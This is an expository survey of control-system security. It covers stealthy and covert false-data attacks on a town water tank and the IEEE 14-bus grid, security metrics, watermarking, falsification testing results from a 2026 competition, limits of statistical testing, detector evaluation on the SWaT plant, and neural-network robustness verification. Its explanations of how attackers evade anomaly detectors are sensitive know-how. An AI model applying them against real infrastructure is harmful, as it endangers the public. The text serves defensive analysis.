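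In an example with seven connected tanks, the operator cares about the level in tank 6 but measures only tank 1. The attacker adds a repeating pattern of false commands to the pump. The level in tank 6 moves well away from its target, while the detector's output stays below its alarm threshold of 1.

This is because, in the published equations, the controller soon corrects tank 1, but tank 6 keeps 99.9% of any deviation from one step to the next, so small disturbances accumulate there. If we run the equations for 40 steps, tank 1 strays by at most about 0.25 units and tank 6 ends up roughly 2 units low. The detector adds up the squared deviations of tank 1, so it would raise the alarm after about 50 steps if the attack went on. The equations use feedback from the level in tank 2, although the operator is supposed to measure only tank 1. With feedback from tank 1 instead, tank 6 falls about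 half as far, which is still several times the deviation in tank 1. A sensor in tank 6 would be an obvious remedy.

### Reachable sets and the output-to-output gain

In the town's tank, the gap between estimate and truth can grow for as long as the attack lasts, because nothing pulls the level back. If 10% of any deviation disappeared between checks, the attacker could still push the estimate by 2 centimetres each time, but the gap would stop growing at 20 centimetres, where the push and the decay cancel out. A stealthy attacker could then produce only gaps between −20 and +20 centimetres. This interval is a simple example of a reachable set.

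With more than a few variables, engineers can't compute the reachable set exactly, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) proposes two measures, the ellipsoid's volume and its distance from critical states that would endanger the plant. Since the ellipsoid contains the whole set, a positive distance proves that no stealthy attack within the model can reach a critical state. If the ellipsoid touches a critical state, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie in a part of the ellipsoid that no such attack can reach.

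The distance seems to me more useful than the volume, because a large set may consist mostly of harmless states and a thin one with little volume can still include a dangerous state. Minimising volume can also lead to absurd designs. Anand and colleagues point out that, for a plant that is stable by itself, the trivial solution is to switch off the feedback, since false sensor readings then can't affect the plant. Murguia and colleagues avoid this by requiring the redesigned controller to keep a given level of performance when there is no attack.

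The output-to-output gain compares the damage with the trace it leaves:

gain = maximum of (sum of squared performance losses) / (sum of squared residuals)

The sums run over unlimited time, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a horizon. For the tank whose deviations decay by 10%, with the estimation gap as the loss, the gain is 1, so an attacker can cause at most one unit of squared error for each unit of squared residual. For the town's actual tank, the gain is infinite.

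### When the possible damage is unbounded

Whether undetected harm has a limit depends on the plant and on which channels the attacker controls. According to *On the Computation of Worst Attacks* (2017), unbounded attacks on sensors depend on the plant's unstable poles, which are natural motions that grow without control. The town's tank is a borderline case because its deviations neither grow nor shrink, but this still allows the slow drift described above.

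Unbounded attacks on actuators depend on unstable zeros, which are growing patterns of input that have no effect on the sensors. Suppose a plant's sensor deviation equals the attacker's previous push minus 1.2 times the one before. If each push is 1.2 times as large as the last, the two terms cancel. An attacker who begins with a push of 0.001 causes one tiny deviation and none afterwards, while the push grows to about 9 after 50 steps. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) calls this a zero-dynamics attack.

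If a plant has more actuators than sensors, an attacker can also hide by using one actuator to mask the effect of another, as *Dual Rate Control for Security in Cyber-physical Systems* (2015) shows for two inputs and one output. Reading the sensors more often than the commands change can remove some unstable zeros, because the extra readings may reveal a pattern that slower readings miss. Faster sampling doesn't help if the attacker controls all the sensors.

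An infinite impact metric is a serious warning, but it can't be used to compare two designs that both have one. Researchers have therefore changed the calculation in two ways. One version counts only attacks after which the plant eventually returns to its normal state. The other limits the total energy of the false data, which makes the result finite for any stable control loop but dependent on the chosen limit.

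### Recovering the true state from falsified sensors

If the utility gives its tank three level sensors, the operators can sometimes work out the true level during the attack. Suppose that it is 3 metres:

| Falsified sensors | Readings (m) | What the operators can tell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | The readings agree |
| One | 3.0, 3.0, 4.5 | The majority gives the true level |
| Two | 3.0, 4.5, 4.5 | Something is wrong, but the majority gives a false level |
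| Three | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | The readings agree on a false level |

So the operators can detect two falsified sensors but correct only one. If two are falsified, the readings could also come from a tank at 4.5 metres with one falsified sensor, and no calculation can distinguish the two cases. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) proves that, in general, a system can correct q falsified sensors exactly when it can detect 2q.

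The sensors can measure different things. A flow meter, for example, may help to determine a level. Engineers call a system observable if its readings over time determine its state. In a linear system without noise, operators can recover the state despite k falsified sensors if and only if the system remains observable whichever 2k sensors are removed, according to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015). As in the table, if two different states produce readings that differ on only 2k sensors, an attacker can falsify k of them to match the wrong state. Both states then explain the readings equally well, each with k falsified sensors. Recovery is therefore impossible once the attacker controls half of the sensors or more.

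If the attacker may control r actuators as well as k sensors, the readings left after removing any 2k sensors must determine the state even when the inputs from any 2r actuators are unknown. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves that this condition is necessary too. Noise weakens all these results. When there is noise, Lee and colleagues can guarantee only that the estimate is within a certain distance of the truth, and a small enough falsification looks like noise.

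The utility can use the condition to work out how many falsified sensors it can tolerate, but not how many an attacker is likely to control. If the three sensors share a PLC, an attacker could control all of them.

### The security index of a power grid

The security index applies the resource metric to individual components. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) defines an actuator's index as the smallest number of sensors and actuators, including the actuator itself, that an attacker must control to misuse it without leaving a trace in the readings. The paper calculates the index for the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model of a small power grid. A bus is a node where lines, generators or consumers connect. The model has five generators and seven sensors, and the attacker can also change the electricity consumption at four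 buses.

| Generator | Security index | Likelihood of attack, according to Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Medium |
| 2 | 2 | High |
| 3 | 5 | Low |
| 4 | 4 | Medium |
| 5 | 6 | Low |

Generator 2 has the lowest index because it connects to the rest of the grid only through bus 2, where the attacker can also control consumption. If the generator's output rises and consumption at the bus rises to match, nothing changes anywhere else.

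Anand and colleagues read a low index as a high likelihood because an attack that needs fewer components is easier to carry out. This is reasonable if all components are about equally hard to compromise and the attacker wants to stay hidden, but often neither is true. Six components behind one control-room server may take less work to compromise than two in separate locked substations. The index also leaves out the attacker's goals, the attacker's knowledge of the grid and how much damage the generator could do. Turning this count of components into a probability would require data on real attackers, which the calculation doesn't include.

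The index can also make an attack look harder than it is, since it requires the attacker to leave no trace. A real detector ignores residuals below its threshold, so an attacker who accepts a small residual may need fewer components. Milošević and colleagues give an example of a plant with one actuator and one protected sensor. The index is infinite because the actuator slightly affects the sensor, but it falls to 1 if the coefficient for this effect is changed from 0.01 to 0. In practice, noise might hide such a slight effect.

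Ordinary changes to the grid can also change how vulnerable a generator is. If bus 3 and its generator separate from the rest of the grid as an independent microgrid, the index of generator 3 drops from 5 to 2, and it goes from being one of the safest generators to one of the two most vulnerable. An operator would have to calculate the index for every configuration the grid might take.

Calculating the index is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large system. The straightforward method is to try every combination of components. The 14-bus model has only 16 components, but with 100 there are about 72 million combinations of six that include a given generator. Milošević and colleagues therefore propose a robust index, which uses the pattern of connections but not the exact coefficients. A computer can calculate it with a standard method for finding the lowest-weight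 set of links whose removal splits a network in two. This takes less than a hundredth of a second for the 14-bus model.

The robust index is never lower than the exact one. A low robust index therefore means that a component is vulnerable in every configuration, but a high one is little assurance of security. Generator 3, for example, has a robust index of 6, yet an attacker needs only two components to avoid detection once the microgrid separates. Gracy, Milošević and Sandberg (2020), in *Actuator Security Index for Structured Systems*, compromise by calculating the value that the exact index has for almost all coefficients.

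The exact index can also help guide design. Adding an unprotected sensor raises it by at most one, while adding a protected sensor can raise it by more. Adding an actuator never raises the index and may lower it, because the attacker gains another way to cancel the traces of an attack. Adding a spare pump for reliability may therefore make a hidden attack easier.

### Covert attacks and watermarks

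An attacker who controls both actuators and sensors can erase the traces of an attack. In a covert attack, the attacker sends a false command, uses a model of the plant to predict the command's effect on the sensor readings, and subtracts this effect before the readings reach the controller. If the model is perfect, the detector receives the same readings it would have received without the attack, so no alarm threshold can reveal it.

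If the attacker's model is imperfect, some of the effect remains. Suppose an attacker raises the town's tank by 1 metre but underestimates the pump's effect by 5%. The attacker subtracts 95 centimetres, leaving 5, which is well below the threshold of 20. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) finds more generally that detection depends on whether the attacker's modelling error is large compared with the noise. Keeping the plant's details secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker who starts without a model can learn one, as *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) shows. But the attacker has to be inside the network to learn it, and *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) investigates whether defenders could detect the attacker at that stage.

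One defence is watermarking, in which the controller adds a small, secret, random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. This works well against replay attacks, in which the attacker plays back old readings, because those readings reflect an old signal, not the current one. Without a watermark, replayed readings can go undetected in many linear systems. For the town's tank, the PLC could run the pump for an extra minute at random times. Each extra minute raises the level by less than a centimetre, and the sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres, so the PLC would have to compare the readings from many extra minutes before it could tell whether they were responding to the pump.

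The theory of dynamic watermarking offers a stronger guarantee. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) explains that if falsified readings pass the watermarking tests indefinitely, the distortion the attacker adds has zero average power. The attacker therefore can't worsen the plant's long-run average performance without being detected. But any attack that ends has zero average power over an infinite time, even if it floods a pumping station in an afternoon. The guarantee doesn't limit the damage in a plant's worst hour, which for many plants matters more than the average.

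Most of this work also assumes that the attacker can't reach the actuators, according to *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023). A covert attacker can reach them. The attacker can let the watermark through to the plant, where it affects the readings as usual, and then subtract only the false command's effect from the readings, leaving the watermark's effect intact.

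Multiplicative watermarking is better suited to this case. A secret filter scrambles each reading before it enters the network, and a matching filter unscrambles it at the other end. An attacker who subtracts the predicted effect from a scrambled reading leaves an error after unscrambling. Without an attack, the two filters cancel out, so the plant's performance doesn't suffer. Ordinary watermarks, by contrast, disturb the plant all the time, and *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026) mentions higher control costs and shorter actuator life. The filters protect the plant only while they stay secret, so some designs keep switching filters.

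Researchers are now extending watermarks to plants that nobody can describe with equations. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) replaces the plant model with a learned one, so that a controller can look for the response to its watermark in camera images. The accuracy of the learned model limits how well this check works.

### Attackers and operators with imperfect knowledge

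Operators don't know their own plants exactly either. Suppose that a utility considers ten models of its plant equally plausible, and that the worst stealthy attack would lower the tank by 10 centimetres in eight of them, by 50 in another and by 200 in the last. The utility can summarise these results in several ways:

| Risk measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Average over all ten models | 33 cm |
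| Value-at-risk at 10% | Smallest limit that holds with at least 90% probability | 50 cm |
| Conditional value-at-risk | Average of the losses that reach or exceed this limit | 125 cm |
| Worst case | Largest loss | 200 cm |

A utility that can tolerate 50 centimetres but not 2 metres shouldn't rely on the expected loss. All the measures except the worst case also require a probability for each model, and here the utility simply assumed that the ten models were equally likely.

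An attacker who is also unsure which model is right has to choose one attack for all ten, and it may trigger the alarm in some of them. Anand and colleagues count the loss as zero wherever the alarm sounds. This again assumes that detection ends the attack immediately, which is optimistic for a plant whose operators need hours to regain control.

Worst-case damage can sometimes be bounded without any probabilities. Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2025), in *Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems under Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, divide a system into a part that the operator knows and a part that the operator can't model in detail. They assume only that the unknown part amplifies the energy of incoming signals by no more than a fixed factor, and they calculate an upper bound on the damage to the known part. They demonstrate the method in simulations of the power grid of Sweden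 and northern Denmark. Most of these methods are still hard to apply to large systems, because the usual computation time grows at least with the cube of the number of state variables. Ten times as many variables take at least a thousand times as long, and a model of the Swedish grid has about 3,100.

### What linear models miss

A linear model is usually accurate near the plant's normal operating point, but a successful attacker moves the plant away from that point. The town's pump is either on or off, whereas a linear model allows any flow, including a negative one. Once the water reaches the rim of the tank, further growth in the "unbounded" error makes no difference, so the linear model exaggerates the damage. It understates the damage in other cases. Losing another 10 centimetres of water does little harm until the pump runs dry, and then it may destroy the pump. The squared losses in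 the output-to-output gain have no such jump.

The model also assumes that every attack puts false data on a channel and that the attacker cannot alter the detector. At the Israeli refrigeration plant, the attacker changed the alarm limits and protection thresholds, so an earlier calculation of the greatest possible damage for a given τ would no longer have applied.

Some results do carry over to nonlinear plants. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition about removing 2k sensors to one class of them. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023), however, finds that for a common type of nonlinear model, an attacker can design a stealthy attack without knowing the control commands or how they act on the plant. Anand and colleagues still list the lack of metrics for stealthy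 attacks on nonlinear systems as an open problem. For a plant with on-off pumps, relief valves and shutdown logic, engineers may have no formula for the worst stealthy attack and would then have to search for damaging attacks in simulation.

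## What can testing show about a system's worst case?

Engineers search for damaging attacks in simulation using falsification, in which an optimiser looks for inputs that make a model of the plant violate a stated requirement. As with any test, finding nothing doesn't prove that no damaging input exists. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on how often the remaining failures occur, but only if nobody is deliberately choosing the inputs, as an attacker would.

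### Turning a requirement into a number

Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Each requirement has a margin, which is positive if a simulated run satisfies the requirement and negative if it doesn't. (Most papers call this number "robustness".) For the requirement "the level always stays below c", it is

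margin = minimum over time of c − x(t)

Suppose c is 4.5 metres and the engineer simulates two attacks on the town's tank:

| | Start | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in attack 1 (m) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | |
| 4.5 − level | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Level in attack 2 (m) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | |
| 4.5 − level | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Attack 1 comes within 30 centimetres of a violation, and attack 2 causes one.

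The margin for "eventually" is the maximum difference instead of the minimum, which suits requirements about recovery. Suppose the level must return to 2 metres within three hours of an attack, and the hourly levels are 1.0, 1.4, 1.9 and 1.7. The differences from 2 metres are −1.0, −0.6, −0.1 and −0.3, so the margin is −0.1, which means the tank missed its recovery target by 10 centimetres.

The optimiser proposes an input, the simulator runs it, and a monitor program computes the margin. The optimiser uses that margin to choose the next input, and the search stops when the margin falls below zero. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

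The same method can search for stealthy attacks. The engineer writes the requirement "if the residual always stays below the threshold, the level always stays below 4.5 metres" and lets the optimiser choose false sensor readings. Any violation is an attack that overfills the tank without raising the alarm. The optimiser needs only a simulator, so it can handle systems with on-off pumps and relief valves.

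However, requirements of the form "if A, then B" can mislead the search, because their margin is the larger of B's margin and the negative of A's. One test requirement for a simulated car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. If the engine peaks at 4,000 rpm and the speed at 30, B's margin is 5 and the negative of A's is 1,000, so the requirement's margin is 1,000. That margin doesn't change if the speed rises to 34, so it gives the optimiser no information about how close the speed is to its limit.

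### Results of the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify models of computer-controlled physical systems, has a category for falsification, in which tools search for inputs that make a model violate a requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results. The models include a car with an automatic transmission, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, a pacemaker, and a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. Each tool had ten runs per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Where the checking software supported the model, an organiser re-ran the inputs the tools had found to confirm the violations.

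The table compares random inputs with three of the eight tools on the car with the automatic transmission. CRLFal learns by trial and error which inputs bring the system closer to a violation, and was allowed only 100 simulations per run. ForeSee selects which part of the requirement to attack and then optimises numerically. GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those runs took.

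| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 35 for 4 s | 10 (157) | 10 (34) | 10 (108) | 10 (31) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) |

The organisers declined to name a winner. GPT-5 found an input that violated the speed limit on its first attempt in every run, but it needed over three times as many simulations as random inputs did to violate the fourth-gear requirement.

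A related experiment suggests why. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, as the optimiser. With at most 100 simulations per run, it matched or beat the best tool of the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. On six, it succeeded at the first attempt in every run. The variables' names helped a lot. A still smaller model that saw only numbered inputs and the margin took 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit, and failed in one run of ten. Given the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "brake" as well, it took 1.4 simulations on average and never failed. The gear requirements are harder for a language model because gears change in whole steps, so the margin often doesn't change when the input does.

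An attacker who copies a plant's control program along with its labels might get the same kind of help. Both experiments used models from 2025, so stronger models may well need fewer simulations.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search for a violation is weak evidence that none exists, as the steam condenser shows. A neural network controls the condenser and must keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the simulation. In 2025, FReaK, which builds a simplified model of the plant and uses it to calculate promising inputs, violated this requirement in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK didn't take part in 2026, and no tool that tried that year succeeded. Someone who saw only the 2026 results could have concluded that the neural network controlled the condenser safely.

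The result also depends on which inputs the engineer allows, and this choice acts as a threat model. Another requirement for the car is that after shifting into first gear it stays there for 2.5 seconds. When the competition let participants choose the shape of the throttle and brake signals, random search found a violation in only one run out of ten, after 923 simulations. When the signals had to stay constant for a few seconds and then jump, it found one in all ten runs, after 21 simulations on average. A driver rarely produces such jumps, but an attacker who sends false commands over the car's network can.

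A counterexample is much stronger evidence, though it also needs checking. The organisers couldn't confirm some of the violations reported by FalCAuN, a tool that checks signals only at separate moments and can miss what happens between them. Even a confirmed violation is only shown in the model, so engineers have to try the attack on real equipment, or at least inspect the part of the design it exploits, before they know that the plant has the weakness.

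### What failure-free tests prove

Suppose an engineer runs n independent random tests and none fails. If each test had probability p of failing, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is about 5%, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). This falls to 5% when λt is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a common requirement for critical aircraft systems, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would need 34 years. Butler and Finelli conclude from such calculations that testing can't establish failure rates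 this low (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They ask what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 10% chance of surviving the next year. After a billion hours without a failure, it has only a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

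Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, a sevenfold increase in testing time didn't quite triple the average time between failures. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

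Slow systems are an exception, at least in principle. The tank's PLC takes a reading every six minutes, so three billion hours of operation produce 30 billion readings. If a computer can test one reading in a tenth of a second, a thousand computers would finish in about five weeks. But this calculation treats every reading as an independent trial, and the simulator would have to model events that happen once in a billion hours accurately.

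### Why these limits don't apply to an attacker

Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that the tests must be statistically representative of real use, and that reliability always refers to a particular environment. An attacker changes that environment, so a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years is no safer than any other if the attacker knows which input triggers it.

In the competition, for example, random search made ten runs of 1,500 simulations without violating the speed limit. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 failure-free tests show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.02% of random inputs break the limit. That bound is sound, but full throttle for all 20 seconds, an input any driver could guess, takes the simulated car to 120.2 and breaks the limit. With full throttle for only the first part of the run and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6, which is just within the limit.

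The 0.02% is the share of randomly drawn inputs that cause a failure, but an attacker needs only one. Security depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find. Random tests can't show that none exists, however many pass. Neither can fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many altered inputs, nor a search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, to fool a neural network.

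Part-X, one entrant in the competition, is designed to get a better limit from fewer simulations. It fits a statistical model to the margins and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of inputs that fail. For a requirement that the five cars keep their distance from one another, this interval was zero to zero. That can't be right, because Part-X found violations in all ten runs. Random search found six violations in about 8,400 simulations, which suggests that roughly one input in 1,400 fails. Khandait and colleagues don't analyse these intervals in depth. An engineer who relied on them would have been misled about random failures, and even more so about attacks.

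### Rare events, likely failures and conformal prediction

Rare-event simulation estimates very small probabilities with fewer simulated days or runs than ordinary simulation needs. Suppose a sewage basin overflows only if its pump fails on a day of heavy rain, and each of these happens independently on one day in a thousand. Ordinary simulation would need about a million days to produce one overflow. With a method called importance sampling, the engineer can make each event happen independently on half of the simulated days, so that a quarter of all days end in an overflow. The engineer then multiplies each overflow by (0.001 × 0.001)/(0.5 × 0.5), or four in a million, to correct for the exaggeration. The estimated probability of an overflow on any given day is a quarter of that, or one in a million. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes a tool that estimated the probabilities of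 rare events in a model of a sewage system, using a version of STL for random processes.

The correction is valid only if the original probabilities are right. An attacker can make them wrong by stopping the pump during heavy rain, which raises the probability of an overflow that day from one in a thousand to nearly one.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail, given a model of how likely each disturbance is. Suppose sensor errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and errors that add up to 40 centimetres over eight readings make the PLC overfill the tank. Eight errors of 5 centimetres are about a trillion times as likely as one of 40 and seven of zero, so the search will report the slow drift. Ranking failures by likelihood is useful for finding realistic accidents, and in this case the drift also happens to resemble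 a stealthy attack. But the ranking is irrelevant to an attacker who controls the sensor and can produce an error of 40 centimetres as easily as one of 5. An engineer who fixes only the most likely failures may therefore miss the one an attacker would choose.

Conformal prediction uses past runs to set a limit for the next one without assuming any particular probability distribution. Suppose an engineer records a tank's highest level on each of 99 days and ranks the results from lowest to highest. If the 95th value is 4.2 metres, the chance that the next day's peak exceeds 4.2 metres is at most 5%. This holds if all 100 days are alike, because the new day is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and only five of the 100 places are above the 95th.

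The method assumes that all days are alike (exchangeability), and an attack breaks that assumption. Some versions tolerate a limited difference between past and future days, but the engineer has to choose the limit, and an attacker may exceed it. The guarantee is also an average over days, so a bound that holds on 95% of days can fail on every day with an attack if attacks occur on 5% of days or fewer.

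### Testing attack detectors on a real water plant

Physical test beds remove one source of doubt because their pumps and sensors are real, not simulated with equations. The best-known is the Secure Water Treatment plant (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), it is a small working plant with six treatment stages that produces about five gallons of clean water a minute. Researchers mostly use a 2015 recording of seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* reports 41 attacks, while *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports 36.

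A detector's score on this recording depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. One attack disrupted the plant's filtration for ten hours, or 7,200 readings at one every five seconds. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that raises the alarm once during an attack gets credit for every reading in it. A program that ignores the data and raises the alarm at random on one reading in a thousand would have a 99.9% chance of getting full credit for those ten hours. *PhaseNet++* (2026), which presents a new detector, avoids the rule for a similar reason. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that the ranking of detectors can change substantially with the score, the tuning and how researchers divide the data.

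A more serious problem is that a detector may recognise only attacks like those in its training data. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested three published machine-learning detectors on data from a laboratory gas pipeline that included 35 types of attack in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data and measured how many of the omitted attacks each detector still caught.

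The share of malicious parameter changes that one detector caught fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. For another detector, the rate for malicious commands that change the state of devices fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. But two of the detectors still caught nearly all malicious function codes without having trained on any. False alarms hardly increased in any of the experiments, so an owner who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the drop in detection.

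The researchers also removed single types of attack from the training data. Three of these types replaced the pressure reading with random values. Two used absurd numbers, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught them without specific training. The third mostly used values within the normal range, and detection dropped sharply when it was left out. So the detectors did worst on the attack that most resembled normal operation, and a careful attacker would aim for that resemblance. The study covers only three detectors and one small pipeline, but its method would work on any data with labelled types of attack.

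Training on normal data alone avoids memorising attacks, but Kus and colleagues note that such detectors generally miss more attacks and raise more false alarms. *PhaseNet++* trains this way and sets its alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on held-back normal data. As in conformal prediction, a similar method, the threshold controls the false alarm rate on days like the recorded ones but does not by itself limit how many attacks the detector will miss. About 1% of checks on such days will raise a false alarm, which comes to about 14 a day at one check a minute. The normal data also have to be clean, because a detector trained on data recorded while an intruder was in the plant may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

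Live exercises come closer to a real attack because the attackers can respond to the defences. iTrust, the research centre that runs SWaT, has held them regularly since 2017, with teams attacking the working plant while researchers and companies try out their detectors (iTrust, *Datasets* page). After the 2019 exercise, iTrust (2020) wrote that detectors based on the physical process needed much more work to combine very high detection rates with very few false alarms. Detectors may have improved a lot since then, but another high score on the 2015 recording would be weak evidence of that. A better test would be a new exercise in which the attackers have studied the detector beforehand.

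## What can be proved about a neural network's robustness?

Random tests can't rule out a damaging input, but a computer can sometimes prove that a neural network has none within a small region of inputs. Suppose the town's water utility points a camera at a gauge on the tank, and a neural network classifies each image as "below 4 metres" or "4 metres or more". An attacker may be able to find an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that makes the network report a low level when the tank is nearly full.

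A network is locally robust at an image if no adversarial example exists close to it. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use the most common definition. Take an image x₀ with the correct label y₀, and let every pixel value change by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

its highest-scoring class is y₀ for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε in every pixel value

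Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to two steps, which few people would notice. Testing every permitted image is infeasible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with five possible settings for each, the number of permitted images has more than 2,100 digits.

### Upper and lower limits on robust accuracy

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and at which it is locally robust. An attack program searches for adversarial examples and gives an upper limit, because each one it finds shows that the network isn't robust at the corresponding test image. A verifier tries to prove robustness and gives a lower limit. Suppose that out of 100 images the network misclassifies 10, an attack succeeds on 25 others, and a verifier proves robustness for 50. The robust accuracy is then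 between 50% and 65%, because the other 15 images remain undecided.

The undecided images can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results at ε = 2/255 for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image. It proved robustness for 66.0% of images with the smaller network and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. With a wider version of the network, it proved robustness for 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The smaller network has the higher certified accuracy (the share of images with a proof), but the wider one may be more robust.

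### Defences that only hid the gradient

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient to find how to change each pixel to increase the network's error fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, moves back into the permitted region if the step has left it, and repeats.

Around 2018, several defences seemed to stop such attacks but had only made the gradient useless. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack never leaves its starting point. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

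An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites several papers in which stronger attacks broke published defences, including *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). A defence that has withstood only attacks designed without knowledge of it has therefore passed a weak test.

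Standard attacks can also fail when nobody has deliberately obscured the gradient. The 2026 competition included 60 artificial problems, some with counterexamples that their designers had made hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD, found none of these counterexamples, while the best tool found 45.

### Intervals and linear bounds

A verifier can avoid searching altogether by calculating limits on the network's output. Most of the networks in question are built from ReLU functions, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Take a very small network,

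f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The requirement is that the output is always at least 0.7.

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for each step in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and adding the two ranges gives an output between 0.6 and 1.4. Since 0.6 is less than 0.7, the method fails to prove the requirement.

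Yet the requirement holds. Without the ReLUs, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval method gets its lower bound of 0.6 by setting x₂ to 0.3 in the first term and 0.1 in the second, although x₂ has the same value in both terms for any given input. Linear bound propagation avoids this error by keeping each quantity as a formula in x₁ and x₂ and inserting numbers only at the end. The x₂ terms then cancel, which proves that the output is at least 0.8.

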